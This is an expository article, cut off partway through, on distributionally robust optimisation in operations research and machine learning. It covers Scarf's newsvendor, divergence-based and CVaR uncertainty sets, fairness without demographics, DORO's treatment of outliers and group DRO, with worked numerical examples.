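# Distributionally robust optimisation: group DRO, adversarial training and how they relate

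## What distributionally robust optimisation asks for

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a family of methods for making decisions when the probability distribution behind the data is uncertain. The user specifies a set of possible distributions, and the method looks for the decision, or in machine learning the model, whose highest expected loss across that set is as low as possible. DRO developed in operations research, the mathematical study of planning problems such as stock-keeping. In machine learning it covers both group DRO, which trains a model for the group of cases it handles worst, and adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered to mislead it.

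### The average and what it hides

A supervised model learns from examples. Each example $z=(x,y)$ pairs an input $x$, such as an X-ray, with a label $y$, such as a diagnosis. Write $\theta$ for the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and $\ell(\theta;z)$ for the loss on one example, which grows as the prediction gets worse. If examples arise according to a distribution $P$, the quantity that matters in use is the expected loss $\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;Z)]$. Nobody has $P$ itself. Ordinary training therefore substitutes the $n$ examples at hand, each with weight $1/n$ (the empirical distribution $\hat P_n$), and minimises their average loss:

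$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta;z_i).$$

This is empirical risk minimisation (ERM).

A model can have a low average loss and still do badly on the cases that matter most, as one example from medical imaging shows. A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest drain, a tube placed in the chest. In the data used in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), most of the X-rays in the pneumothorax class already show a drain. Patients with a drain are already being treated and are at much less risk, so detection matters most for patients without one. The classifier did far worse on those patients than it did overall. The drain does not cause the condition, and the link between the two is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in most of the training data but need not hold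 in use.

*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) tests whether reliance on drains explains why pneumothorax classifiers perform differently on men and women, a gap found in earlier work. Drains are not equally common in the X-rays of the two sexes. The performance gap was significant when drains appeared in their natural proportions (p < 0.001), but not once the researchers balanced the presence of drains (p > 0.1). The second result does not prove that the gap is zero, but it supports the paper's claim that reliance on drains explains a large part of it.

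The problem persists in newer models. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a collapse in performance on particular diagnostic findings in models that process images and text together. It repeats the main result on a dataset in which a radiologist had outlined each pneumothorax pixel by pixel. This matters because the labels of an older public collection came from the text of radiology reports and contain known errors.

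Training for average performance can cause such failures as well as hide them. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) notes that high average performance can come at the expense of minority subpopulations, and proposes a different objective. However, *Hidden Stratification* also lists inaccurate subclass labels and subtle visual features among the causes of hidden failures, and weighting the losses differently fixes neither of these.

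### A minimum over models of a maximum over distributions

DRO puts a set $\mathcal{U}$ of distributions, the uncertainty set, where ERM has a single one, and solves

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q\in\mathcal{U}} \; \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta;Z)].$$

The inner maximum is the worst-case risk of the model $\theta$, the largest expected loss it has on any distribution in $\mathcal{U}$. (If no distribution attains the maximum, a supremum replaces it.) The outer minimum picks the model with the smallest worst-case risk. Operations researchers call $\mathcal{U}$ the ambiguity set. In machine learning it usually surrounds a reference distribution, most often $\hat P_n$. The formula is attractive because it guarantees that the model's expected loss in use cannot exceed the worst-case risk, provided the distribution it meets there lies in $\mathcal{U}$.

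Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, point out that two older kinds of optimisation are the extremes of this problem. If $\mathcal{U}$ holds one distribution, the problem becomes stochastic programming, which minimises expected loss under a known distribution. ERM is the case in which that distribution is $\hat P_n$. If $\mathcal{U}$ holds every distribution on some set of outcomes, the worst of them puts all its probability on the outcome with the highest loss, and the problem becomes robust optimisation, which ignores probabilities. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, note that stochastic programming is sensitive to errors in the distribution, which people seldom know precisely. They add that robust optimisation treats every outcome in its set alike, however unlikely, and can be too conservative for practical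 use.

The formula also describes a game. A learner picks $\theta$ to make the expected loss small, and an adversary (the operations research literature says "nature") answers with the distribution in $\mathcal{U}$ that makes it large. Rahimian and Mehrotra trace this reading to John von Neumann's game theory. Under suitable conditions the order of the moves makes no difference:

$$\min_\theta \max_{Q\in\mathcal{U}} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta;Z)] \;=\; \max_{Q\in\mathcal{U}} \min_\theta \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta;Z)].$$

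A saddle point exists if the models $\theta$ and distributions $Q$ both come from convex, compact sets and the expected loss is continuous in each and convex in $\theta$. The adversary's side needs no further condition because expected loss is linear in $Q$. At a saddle point $(\theta^*,Q^*)$, neither the learner nor the adversary can gain by changing only their own choice. The robust model $\theta^*$ also minimises ordinary expected loss under $Q^*$, so DRO amounts in this case to ordinary training on $Q^*$. Neural networks do not meet these conditions because their loss is not convex in the weights. For them, the order in which the players choose matters, and the learner has to do well against an adversary who chooses $Q$ after seeing $\theta$.

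Worst-case expectations also appear in finance, as coherent risk measures. A coherent risk measure maps a random loss to a single number and satisfies four conditions. Adding a fixed amount to every loss adds that amount to the number, scaling every loss scales the number by the same factor, larger losses never lower the number, and the number for a weighted average of two losses is never higher than the same weighted average of their numbers. Rahimian and Mehrotra show that, for bounded losses, the coherent risk measures are exactly the worst-case expectations over convex, compact sets of distributions, so choosing a coherent risk measure also means choosing an uncertainty set.

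### From Scarf's newsvendor to sets built around data

Stochastic programming dates from 1955, when Beale and Dantzig introduced it independently, and robust optimisation from a proposal by Soyster in 1973. DRO began between the two, with Herbert Scarf's 1958 study *A Min-Max Solution of an Inventory Problem*. A newsvendor must order papers before knowing the day's demand, and unsold papers are worth nothing. Scarf supposed that the vendor knows the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of demand and nothing else about its distribution, and asked for the order with the best worst-case expected profit. Das, Dhara and Natarajan (2018), in *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor*, restate his answer. With unit cost $c$, price $p$ and $\eta = 1 - c/p$, the order is

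$$q^* = \mu + \frac{\sigma}{2}\cdot\frac{2\eta-1}{\sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)}},$$

provided that $\eta$ exceeds $\sigma^2/(\mu^2+\sigma^2)$. Below that level the margin is so thin that the vendor should order nothing.

Suppose demand has a mean of 100 papers and a standard deviation of 20, and each paper costs 1 and sells for 5. Then $\eta$ is 0.8 and the rule gives an order of 115. The worst demand distribution for that order is 90 papers with probability 0.8 and 140 with probability 0.2, which gives an expected profit of 360. Any other distribution with the same mean and standard deviation gives at least as much. The order and this worst-case distribution also form a saddle point. Against this distribution, every order from 90 to 140 earns an expected 360 and every order outside that range earns less, so the vendor can't gain by changing the order from 115.

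The standing complaint about the model is that no real market has a demand of exactly 90 or 140. Wang, Glynn and Ye, quoted by Das and colleagues, object that such a decision guards against unrealistic scenarios and may do poorly in more likely ones. Zhu, Zhang and Ye (2006), in *Newsvendor Optimization with Limited Distribution Information*, call Scarf's solution "quite pessimistic". They instead divide the cost of an order by the lowest cost attainable with full knowledge of the distribution, and minimise the largest value of that ratio. In one of their worked cases, with a mean five times the standard deviation, the resulting order costs at most about 10 per cent more than the best order for the true distribution.

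Das and colleagues reply that the vendor uses only the order quantity, not the worst-case distribution. In the example above, normally distributed demand would call for about 117 papers, close to Scarf's 115. The two orders differ much more when a missed sale is very expensive: at $\eta = 0.99$ Scarf's rule gives about 198 papers and the normal distribution about 147. Das and colleagues prove that Scarf's order is also optimal for a particular demand distribution with infinite variance, where extreme days are fairly common. In their experiments it outperformed the order tailored to a standard distribution once they mixed in even a little heavy-tailed demand. The reply works for a vendor who has reason to expect such days, but a vendor whose demand really is mild still pays for about 50 extra papers that will seldom sell.

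For decades researchers mostly used sets like Scarf's, which contain all distributions with a given mean, variance or other such summary. Kuhn and colleagues call these moment ambiguity sets. Delage and Ye, who studied such sets in 2010, gave the field its present name. Very different distributions can share the same moments, so a moment set always includes some that ample data would rule out. Ben-Tal and colleagues in 2013, and Wang, Glynn and Ye in 2016, therefore built sets from the data instead. Such a set contains every distribution within a chosen radius of the reference distribution, and a radius of zero reduces the problem to ERM. Nearly all the sets used in machine learning are derived from this construction or from a list of known groups.

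Statisticians use the word "robust" in a different sense, which can conflict with this one. Huber coined "distributional robustness" for methods that withstand outliers, in practice by giving extreme data points less influence, whereas the worst-case distribution in DRO tends to give them more. Kuhn and colleagues note that many estimators from robust statistics can be obtained by changing DRO to use the best distribution in the set instead of the worst.

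### What the set expresses

The user chooses $\mathcal{U}$ to cover the shifts the model should withstand. For example, *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (2020) lets the mix of inputs change but keeps the relation between input and label fixed. A model trained this way is protected against a hospital that sees different patients, but not against one whose doctors apply the diagnosis differently.

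The size of the uncertainty set matters as much as its shape. Suppose nine in ten pneumothorax X-rays in the training data show a drain, and the set lets this share fall as low as seven in ten. A clinic where no patient yet has a drain lies outside the set, so the guarantee does not cover it. If the set instead includes every distribution over the training examples, the adversary puts all the weight on the example with the highest loss. That example may simply be mislabelled, and the learner gives up accuracy elsewhere to fit it.

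The right size for the set depends on its purpose. *Unifying Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport Theory* (Blanchet, Kuhn and colleagues, 2023) gives two motives. The first is sampling error, because a model that minimises the loss on a finite sample performs better on that sample than it will on new data. In this case the radius can shrink as data accumulates, and DRO approaches ordinary expected-loss minimisation. The second is that the model may be used on a distribution different from the one that produced the data. More data from the original distribution does not narrow that gap, so the radius has to be based on knowledge of where the model will be used. Most of the machine learning work on groups and on altered inputs has this second motive.

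### Ten examples and two adversaries

A small invented example lets us compare the sets numerically. A fixed model has ten training examples in two groups. Group A has eight, one of which is mislabelled and therefore has a high loss, and group B has two. An adversary may also be able to move an input, and each unit the input moves raises its loss by the amount in the last column.

| Examples | Number | Loss on each | Rise in loss per unit moved |
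|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, correctly labelled | 7 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Group A, mislabelled | 1 | 2.6 | 1 |
| Group B | 2 | 1.0 | 3 |

The losses add up to 6.0, so the average loss, which ERM minimises, is 0.6. The mean loss is (7 × 0.2 + 2.6)/8 = 0.5 in group A and 1.0 in group B. Group B's mean loss is twice group A's, but because group B has only a fifth of the examples, the overall average is just 0.1 above group A's mean.

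An adversary can change data like these in two ways. It can reweight the examples, giving some more than a tenth of the weight and others less. The X-rays stay the same but the mix of patients changes, as it would at a hospital with more untreated cases. It can also change the examples themselves, as a different scanner or a person tampering with the images would. Blanchet and colleagues draw the same distinction between corrupted likelihoods and perturbed outcomes, and build a framework in which an adversary may do both at once. Reweighting leads to mixtures of known groups and to sets of distributions bounded by an f-divergence, which measures how far one distribution reweights another. Changing the examples leads to sets bounded by a Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another, and from there to adversarial training.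 An adversary that can only reweight does not need the last column of the table and gains most from examples whose loss is already high, starting with the mislabelled one. An adversary that moves inputs raises the loss most per unit of distance in group B.

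## Uncertainty sets that reweight the training examples

An adversary that can reweight the training examples without limit puts all the weight on the example with the highest loss. Bounding the f-divergence between the adversary's weights and equal weights prevents this.

### The divergence ball as a set of weights

Take a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$. The f-divergence of a distribution $Q$ from the reference distribution $P$ is

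$$D_f(Q\|P)=\mathbb{E}_P\!\left[f\!\left(\frac{dQ}{dP}\right)\right],$$

where $dQ/dP$ is the factor by which $Q$ raises or lowers the probability of each outcome. If the two distributions agree, the factor is 1 everywhere and the divergence is zero. The f-divergence ball of radius $\rho$ contains every $Q$ whose divergence from $P$ is at most $\rho$, and it excludes any $Q$ that gives probability to outcomes impossible under $P$. When $P$ is the empirical distribution, $Q$ can therefore only redistribute probability among the $n$ training examples.

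Let $r_i$ be $n$ times the probability that $Q$ gives to example $i$, and let $\ell_i$ be the model's loss on that example. The worst-case risk becomes

$$\max_{r}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n r_i\ell_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad r_i\ge 0,\quad \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n r_i=1,\quad \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n f(r_i)\le\rho.$$

A weight of 1 leaves an example as it is in ERM, a weight of 2 counts it twice, and a weight of 0 drops it. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, use this form to prove that the worst-case weights can always be chosen so that an example with a higher loss never gets a lower weight and examples with equal losses get the same weight. An example's input, label and group then affect its weight only through its loss.

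The function $f$ determines how fast an example's weight grows with its loss. For the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $f(t)=t\log t$, the weights are proportional to $e^{\ell_i/\gamma}$, with $\gamma$ set by the radius. The growth is exponential, so a few examples with high losses can receive most of the weight.

### Chi-square and CVaR

The chi-square divergence uses $f(t)=(t-1)^2$, and its worst case has a simple formula. Write $\bar\ell$ for the average loss and $s$ for the standard deviation of the losses. Because the weights average 1,

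$$\frac1n\sum_i r_i\ell_i=\bar\ell+\frac1n\sum_i (r_i-1)(\ell_i-\bar\ell)\;\le\;\bar\ell+\sqrt{\rho}\,s.$$

The inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, applied to the deviations of the weights and of the losses. It becomes an equality when the weights rise in a straight line with the loss:

$$r_i=1+\sqrt\rho\,\frac{\ell_i-\bar\ell}{s}.$$

These weights are admissible as long as none is negative, which requires $\sqrt\rho\,(\bar\ell-\min_i\ell_i)\le s$. In the ten examples, the average loss is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.74, so a radius of 0.25 gives a worst-case risk of 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.74, or about 0.97. The formula holds for these examples up to a radius of 3.4. Beyond that, the lowest-loss examples have zero weight, and the worst-case risk rises more slowly than the formula predicts.

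CVaR, the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the examples, limits each weight separately. Its uncertainty set contains all weights that average 1 and lie between 0 and $1/\alpha$, and the adversary gives the maximum weight to the highest losses until the total weight is used up. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) treats CVaR as the limiting case of a family of divergences that also includes chi-square. For the ten examples, CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$ averages the losses of the mislabelled example and one example from group B, which gives 1.8. At $\alpha = 0.1$, only the mislabelled example remains, and CVaR is 2.6.

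| | ERM | Chi-square, radius 0.25 | Kullback-Leibler, radius 0.53 | CVaR, worst 20% | CVaR, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, group A, correctly labelled | 1 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight, group A, mislabelled | 1 | 2.36 | 4.90 | 5 | 10 |
| Weight, each example in group B | 1 | 1.27 | 0.99 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Worst-case risk | 0.6 | 0.97 | 1.54 | 1.8 | 2.6 |

The columns show how each method distributes weight, but they can't be used to rank the methods because radii for different divergences are not on a common scale. Under the Kullback-Leibler divergence at this radius, group B gets slightly less weight than it does in ERM, although its loss is above average.

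Both worst cases have a dual form, which replaces the search over $n$ weights with a search over a single threshold $\eta$. For any $\eta$, write $(\ell_i-\eta)_+$ for the amount by which a loss exceeds $\eta$, or zero if it does not. Then

$$\frac1n\sum_i r_i\ell_i=\eta+\frac1n\sum_i r_i(\ell_i-\eta)\;\le\;\eta+\frac1n\sum_i r_i(\ell_i-\eta)_+.$$

For CVaR, no weight exceeds $1/\alpha$. For chi-square, the average squared weight is at most $1+\rho$, and Cauchy–Schwarz applies again. The best choice of $\eta$ makes both bounds exact:

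$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\inf_\eta\Big\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_i(\ell_i-\eta)_+\Big\},\qquad
\mathcal R_{\chi^2}=\inf_\eta\Big\{\eta+\sqrt{1+\rho}\,\Big(\frac1n\sum_i(\ell_i-\eta)_+^2\Big)^{1/2}\Big\}.$$

Examples with losses below the best $\eta$ have no influence on training. For CVaR over the worst 20 per cent of the ten examples, $\eta=1.0$ is an optimal threshold, and the formula gives 1.0 + 1.6/(0.2 × 10) = 1.8. For chi-square at radius 0.25, the best threshold is about −0.88, which is below every loss, so every example keeps some weight. The dual suits neural networks because, once $\eta$ is fixed, training only has to minimise an average over examples, which ordinary stochastic gradient descent can do.

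### A radius that shrinks and a radius that stays

A radius that only has to cover sampling error can shrink as the sample grows. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, let it shrink as $c/n$ for a constant $c$. By the chi-square formula, the worst-case risk is then

$$\bar\ell+\sqrt{\frac{c\,s^2}{n}}$$

whenever the weights stay non-negative. (They put a factor of one half in the divergence, so their own formula has $2\rho$ in place of $c$.) This expression resembles a standard bound in learning theory. With high probability, a model's true expected loss is at most its average training loss, plus a multiple of $\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}/n}$, plus a term of order $1/n$. A model whose losses vary a great deal can look good on the sample by luck, and the second term penalises it for that.

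Adding such a variance penalty directly to ERM usually makes the objective non-convex, even when the loss is convex. Duchi and Namkoong plot an example with the loss $|\theta-X|$ and five equally likely values of $X$, where the standard deviation has several local minima. The worst-case risk is convex whenever the loss is, because a maximum of convex functions is convex. It also has an advantage where the two objectives differ, because its non-negative weights never reward a higher loss. A variance penalty can reward a model for doing worse on an easy example, since that brings the losses closer together.

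Duchi and Namkoong prove that, with high probability, the robust model's expected loss exceeds the best attainable combination of expected loss and variance penalty by at most a term of order $1/n$. They construct a problem, which they admit is somewhat contrived, in which the robust model's excess loss falls as $(\log n)/n$ while ERM's falls only as $1/\sqrt n$. In their classification experiments, the method improved performance on rare classes and slightly reduced it on common ones. In classical estimation problems where the statistical model is correct, the robust method does worse than ERM, because ERM is already efficient and the robust method adds a bias of order $1/\sqrt n$.

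A fixed radius, meant for a real shift in the population, keeps its full effect as the sample grows. Suppose a sample of 1,000 examples had the same average loss and spread as the ten examples. With $c=2.5$, the radius that shrinks with sample size would fall from 0.25 to 0.0025, and the worst-case risk would fall from 0.97 to about 0.64. A fixed radius of 0.25 would still give 0.97.

### Protecting a minority without group labels

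*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) uses a fixed radius to protect groups that the developer cannot identify. A company that runs a speech recogniser, for example, rarely knows which of its users speak with a minority accent. If the recogniser works badly for those users, some leave and supply no data for the next version. Training the next version then gives even less weight to the ones who stayed.

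Equal treatment at the start does not prevent this. In one of their examples, users form two groups, at −1 and 1, and the model outputs a single number $\theta$. A user's loss is the squared distance from $\theta$, a share $e^{-\text{loss}}$ of each group stays for the next round, and both groups gain the same number of new users. When the groups are equal, ERM chooses $\theta=0$ and everyone has a loss of 1. If one group becomes slightly larger by chance, ERM moves $\theta$ towards it. This lowers that group's loss and raises the other's, so the larger group keeps a greater share of its users. Near the even split, each round multiplies the imbalance by $3/e$, or about 1.1. The fair solution is therefore unstable, and the only other solutions where the process can settle serve just one group.

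Hashimoto and colleagues replace ERM in each round with chi-square DRO. They need only a lower bound $\alpha_{\min}$ on the share of the smallest group, and they set the radius to $(1/\alpha_{\min}-1)^2$. The worst-case risk is then an upper bound on the expected loss of any group whose share is at least $\alpha_{\min}$, so lowering it limits every group's loss. If it stays low enough in each round, retention keeps every group's share above $\alpha_{\min}$, and the bound still holds in the next round. The required level depends on retention and arrival rates that are hard to verify.

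The bound can be very loose. Group B makes up 0.2 of the ten examples, which gives a radius of 16. No reweighting of ten examples has a chi-square divergence above 9, so the ball contains every reweighting. Its worst-case risk is 2.6, while group B's mean loss is 1.0. Even a radius of 4, which is enough to cover group B, gives 2.07. Hashimoto and colleagues recognise that their bound can be loose. It is tight when all members of a group have the same loss, and loose when a group with a low average loss contains a few members with very high losses, as group A does.

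They tested the method in a simulation and with human users. In the simulation, two groups started at equal size. A single linear classifier could be accurate for both, but the best classifier for either group alone did no better than chance on the other. Under ERM, the group that became the minority rapidly lost accuracy after about 300 rounds in most runs. Under DRO, accuracy stayed at 80 per cent, and it was still 75 per cent for a minority that made up 1 per cent of the data.

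The second test used text autocompletion for tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. The researchers trained ten simple language models, five with ERM and five with DRO, on different mixes of the two dialects. They then asked 1,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to type assigned tweets with one of the systems. DRO raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 on a five-point scale and the share willing to continue from 0.7 to 0.85. There was a slight decline for the majority.

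These figures come from a simulation of user numbers based on the survey answers, since a live experiment over many rounds would have cost too much. The workers also typed tweets in a dialect that was not necessarily their own. Their comments suggest that they valued help with slang more than with common words, so part of the benefit may not depend on a lower loss for the minority. Hashimoto and colleagues advise against using the method for loans, criminal justice and admissions, because the high-loss examples that DRO emphasises may not come from the groups that have suffered discrimination.

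### Why the method may change little in classification

Hu and colleagues raise a more basic objection to divergence balls, which let the adversary set the weight of every example separately. They prove that in classification, training against such an adversary can still produce a model that is optimal for the training distribution.

Their argument starts with the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one. Two classifiers with the same error rate then have the same set of losses up to order, and hence the same worst-case risk. Hu and colleagues prove that, as long as the worst-case risk is below 1, it rises strictly with the ordinary error rate. Once it reaches 1, every classifier with a higher error rate also has a worst-case risk of 1. The chi-square ball shows why. For an error rate $e$, the variance of the losses is $e(1-e)$, so the worst-case risk is

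$$e+\sqrt{\rho\,e(1-e)}\qquad\text{for } e\le\frac{1}{1+\rho},$$

and 1 for any larger $e$. At radius 0.25, an error rate of 0.1 gives 0.25 and an error rate of 0.2 gives 0.4.

This ordering can favour the wrong classifier. For example, one classifier might get both examples in group B wrong and everything else right, while another gets three of group A's eight examples wrong and everything else right. Their worst-case risks at radius 0.25 are 0.40 and 0.53, so the method selects the first, even though it fails on all of group B. The theorem holds for any model and any amount of data, and it also applies to using worst-case error to choose settings such as the strength of regularisation.

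However, training rarely uses the 0-1 loss, because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. It uses a surrogate such as the cross-entropy loss. Common surrogates are classification-calibrated, which means that a model that can represent any function and is trained on the true distribution reaches the lowest possible error rate on that distribution. Hu and colleagues prove that DRO with such a loss gives the same predictions as the best classifier for the training distribution, wherever the worst-case distribution puts probability. For the Kullback-Leibler divergence, that covers all the inputs that occur in training. They assume that $f$ is differentiable, that the learner knows the true training distribution, that the model can represent any measurable function, and that the loss treats all classes alike.

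The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that, for some input, the robust model predicted a label other than the most likely one. That prediction could be optimal only if the adversary gave the less likely label a higher weight. But the model has a lower loss on the label it predicts, so the adversary could raise the expected loss by shifting weight to the most likely label. The original weights were therefore not the worst case.

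Hu and colleagues add a result for limited models and finite data. It applies to a differentiable loss and a model with a single numerical output, such as a deep network for binary classification. Any stationary point of DRO on the training data, meaning a point where the gradient vanishes, is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss, whose slope is the original slope multiplied by a factor that never falls as the loss grows. This holds because the adversary's weights depend only on the losses, so they can be absorbed into the loss function. If the original loss is convex and the model is linear in its parameters, the two problems share a global optimum. Under a mild condition, which always holds for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the steeper version of a convex calibrated loss of the usual kind is also calibrated. Training therefore still aims at the best classifier for the training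 distribution, but is more sensitive to outliers.

This last result is weaker than it may sound. The steeper loss depends on the adversary's weights at the solution, so nobody can write it down before solving the DRO problem. Two calibrated losses can also produce different classifiers when the model is limited, and the steeper one may well make fewer mistakes on a minority, although Hu and colleagues show that nothing in the method ensures this.

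In regression, users typically train with the same loss they care about in use. DRO can then make a model robust in terms of that loss, and the steeper loss is desirable, although outliers become a greater danger. The theorems also don't apply to uncertainty sets in which the adversary cannot weight each example separately, so Hu and colleagues look for a remedy in such sets. The user sorts the training data into categories, such as classes, subclasses or places of collection, and assumes that only their proportions will change. All the examples in a category then share one weight, as in group DRO.

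When the ten examples are weighted by group, with the same chi-square radius of 0.25, each example in group B gets a weight of 2 and each example in group A, including the mislabelled one, gets 0.75. The worst-case risk is 0.7, compared with 0.97 when each example had its own weight and the mislabelled one got the most.

Hu and colleagues compared the approaches with linear models on eight datasets, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence and a radius of 0.5. Ordinary DRO, which weights each example separately, had a higher ordinary error rate than ERM on all eight. On census data about adults' incomes, the worst-case error under a change in class proportions was 30.4 per cent for both ERM and ordinary DRO, and 19.1 per cent for DRO with categories, but the ordinary error rate rose from 15.3 to 18.7 per cent. On a set of satellite images, categories brought no improvement over ERM when class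 proportions changed, but they reduced the worst-case error from 62.1 to 50.5 per cent when the proportions of subclasses changed. The tests measured robustness to exactly the shift that the categories described, so they do not show what happens if the user chooses the wrong categories.

### Outliers

The mislabelled example takes the largest weight in every DRO column of the table above. It accounts for 43 per cent of the average loss in ERM and 63 per cent of the worst-case risk in chi-square DRO at radius 0.25. Hashimoto and colleagues left open whether a method can protect unknown minorities and also resist outliers, since both have high losses.

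Zhai and colleagues studied the problem on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. DRO did worse than ERM there, and its test accuracy fluctuated sharply during training while its training loss fell steadily. They then trained a model with ERM, removed the 200 examples with the highest loss, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000 of the 5,049 training examples. On the remaining data, DRO was stable and performed well. When they flipped 20 per cent of the remaining labels at random, ERM became only slightly worse, while DRO deteriorated sharply. The label flips are clearer evidence that wrong labels harm DRO, because removing high-loss examples may also have removed correctly labelled but difficult ones.

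Their remedy, DORO (distributional and outlier robust optimisation), assumes that a fraction $\epsilon$ of the training data is contaminated. In each batch, the algorithm sorts the examples by loss, sets aside the fraction $\epsilon$ with the highest losses, and applies the CVaR or chi-square dual to the rest. It recomputes the losses for every batch, so an example set aside in one batch can be used in a later one. With $\epsilon=0.1$, DORO removes only the mislabelled example from the ten, and CVaR over the worst 20 per cent of the rest is 1.0, the mean loss of group B. With $\epsilon=0.3$, it also removes group B, and the CVaR falls to 0.2.

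Zhai and colleagues also tested DORO on CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and on CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic comments. The table gives the worst-group accuracy, which is the percentage of correct predictions in the group where the model is least accurate.

| Dataset | ERM | CVaR | CVaR with DORO | Chi-square | Chi-square with DORO |
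|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 | 67.3 | 69.2 |
| CelebA | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 | 67.8 | 68.3 |
| CivilComments | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 | 65.6 | 67.2 |

On CelebA, CVaR without any treatment of outliers has a worst-group accuracy 12.5 points higher than ERM's, but its average accuracy is 82.8 per cent, compared with 95.0 for ERM. The theorems of Hu and colleagues therefore do not make the two equivalent for a neural network. Several of DORO's gains are within the statistical uncertainty, including the half point for chi-square on CelebA, where average accuracy fell by more than a point. DORO improved stability more clearly. On CelebA, it reduced the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across training epochs from 21.5 to 16.8 points for CVaR and from 19.1 to 13.0 for chi-square, though ERM was still steadier, at 8.6.

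DORO trains without group labels, but Zhai and colleagues used them to choose the final model and the values of $\alpha$ and $\epsilon$. They tried several ways of choosing a model without these labels and found none satisfactory. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy peaked at $\epsilon=0.005$. The best $\alpha$ was about 0.25, while the smallest group makes up about 0.8 per cent of the data, so knowing that group's size would not have been enough to set $\alpha$.

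Later work has adopted the filtering idea and questioned its guarantees. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) adds a similar step, removing the worst-fitting fraction of observations, to a method that averages over many plausible distributions and gives extra weight to the unfavourable ones. Without this step, the method tends to overemphasise outliers even though it does not optimise for a single worst case.

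*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) shows that DORO can fail even at estimating a mean from contaminated data. Zhai and colleagues prove that an exact minimiser of DORO's objective comes close to the best DRO risk on clean data, but their algorithm is not guaranteed to find one. It can fail because it identifies outliers heuristically, by their loss under the current model. If the model already fits the outliers, the algorithm can discard genuine examples instead.

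DORO's guarantee is also weaker than necessary when there is no distribution shift. For mean estimation with squared loss and bounded fourth moments, its bound implies an error of order $\epsilon^{1/4}$, while methods from robust statistics achieve $\epsilon^{3/4}$. If 1 per cent of the data is contaminated, these are about 0.32 and 0.03, ignoring constants.

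## Group DRO as the worst mixture of known groups

An adversary that can change only the proportions of known groups, such as Hu and colleagues' categories, cannot single out a mislabelled example. Hu and colleagues limited how far the proportions may shift, and group DRO removes that limit. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) studied group DRO for neural networks and introduced the training algorithm that most later work builds on or uses for comparison.

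### The set of all mixtures

Suppose the training distribution is a mixture of $m$ groups with distributions $P_1,\dots,P_m$. The uncertainty set contains every mixture of them:

$$\mathcal U=\Big\{\sum_{g=1}^m q_gP_g \;:\; q\in\Delta_m\Big\},$$

where the simplex $\Delta_m$ is the set of non-negative weights that sum to 1. Write $L_g(\theta)$ for the model's expected loss on group $g$. Its expected loss on a mixture is linear in the weights, and

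$$\sum_{g} q_gL_g(\theta)\;\le\;\sum_g q_g\max_h L_h(\theta)\;=\;\max_h L_h(\theta).$$

The two sides are equal when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss. The worst-case risk is therefore the largest group loss, and group DRO solves $\min_\theta\max_g L_g(\theta)$. Geometrically, a linear function on a simplex attains its maximum at a vertex, and each vertex puts all the weight on one group, so finding the worst mixture for a given $\theta$ only requires comparing the $m$ group losses.

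In the ten examples, a mixture that gives group B the weight $q$ has an expected loss of $0.5+0.5q$. This is 0.6 at the training proportion of 0.2 and reaches its maximum of 1.0 when group B has all the weight. The mislabelled example affects the mixture's loss only through group A's mean, and its own loss would have to rise from 2.6 to more than 6.6 before group A became the worst group. A single high loss changes the mean of a small group more. If one of the two examples in group B had a loss of 2.6, the group's mean would rise from 1.0 to 1.8.

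The smallest chi-square ball that allows all the weight on group B has a worst-case risk of 2.07, about twice group DRO's bound of 1.0, because it also allows reweighting within groups. Group DRO allows only changes in the groups' proportions, so its guarantee covers only those changes. If the patients in group B at a new hospital differ from those in the training data, the bound of 1.0 does not apply to them.

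### Building groups from a label and an attribute

A user who suspects a spurious correlation can form one group for each combination of the label and the suspect attribute. For the chest X-rays, the diagnosis and the presence of a drain give four groups, one of which is patients with a pneumothorax and no drain.

Sagawa and colleagues built a dataset called Waterbirds to study such groups under controlled conditions. They took a public collection of bird photographs that marks the outline of each bird, cut out every bird and pasted it onto a photograph of water (an ocean or a lake) or land (a bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. In the training set, 95 per cent of the waterbirds appear on water and 95 per cent of the landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird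 on land.

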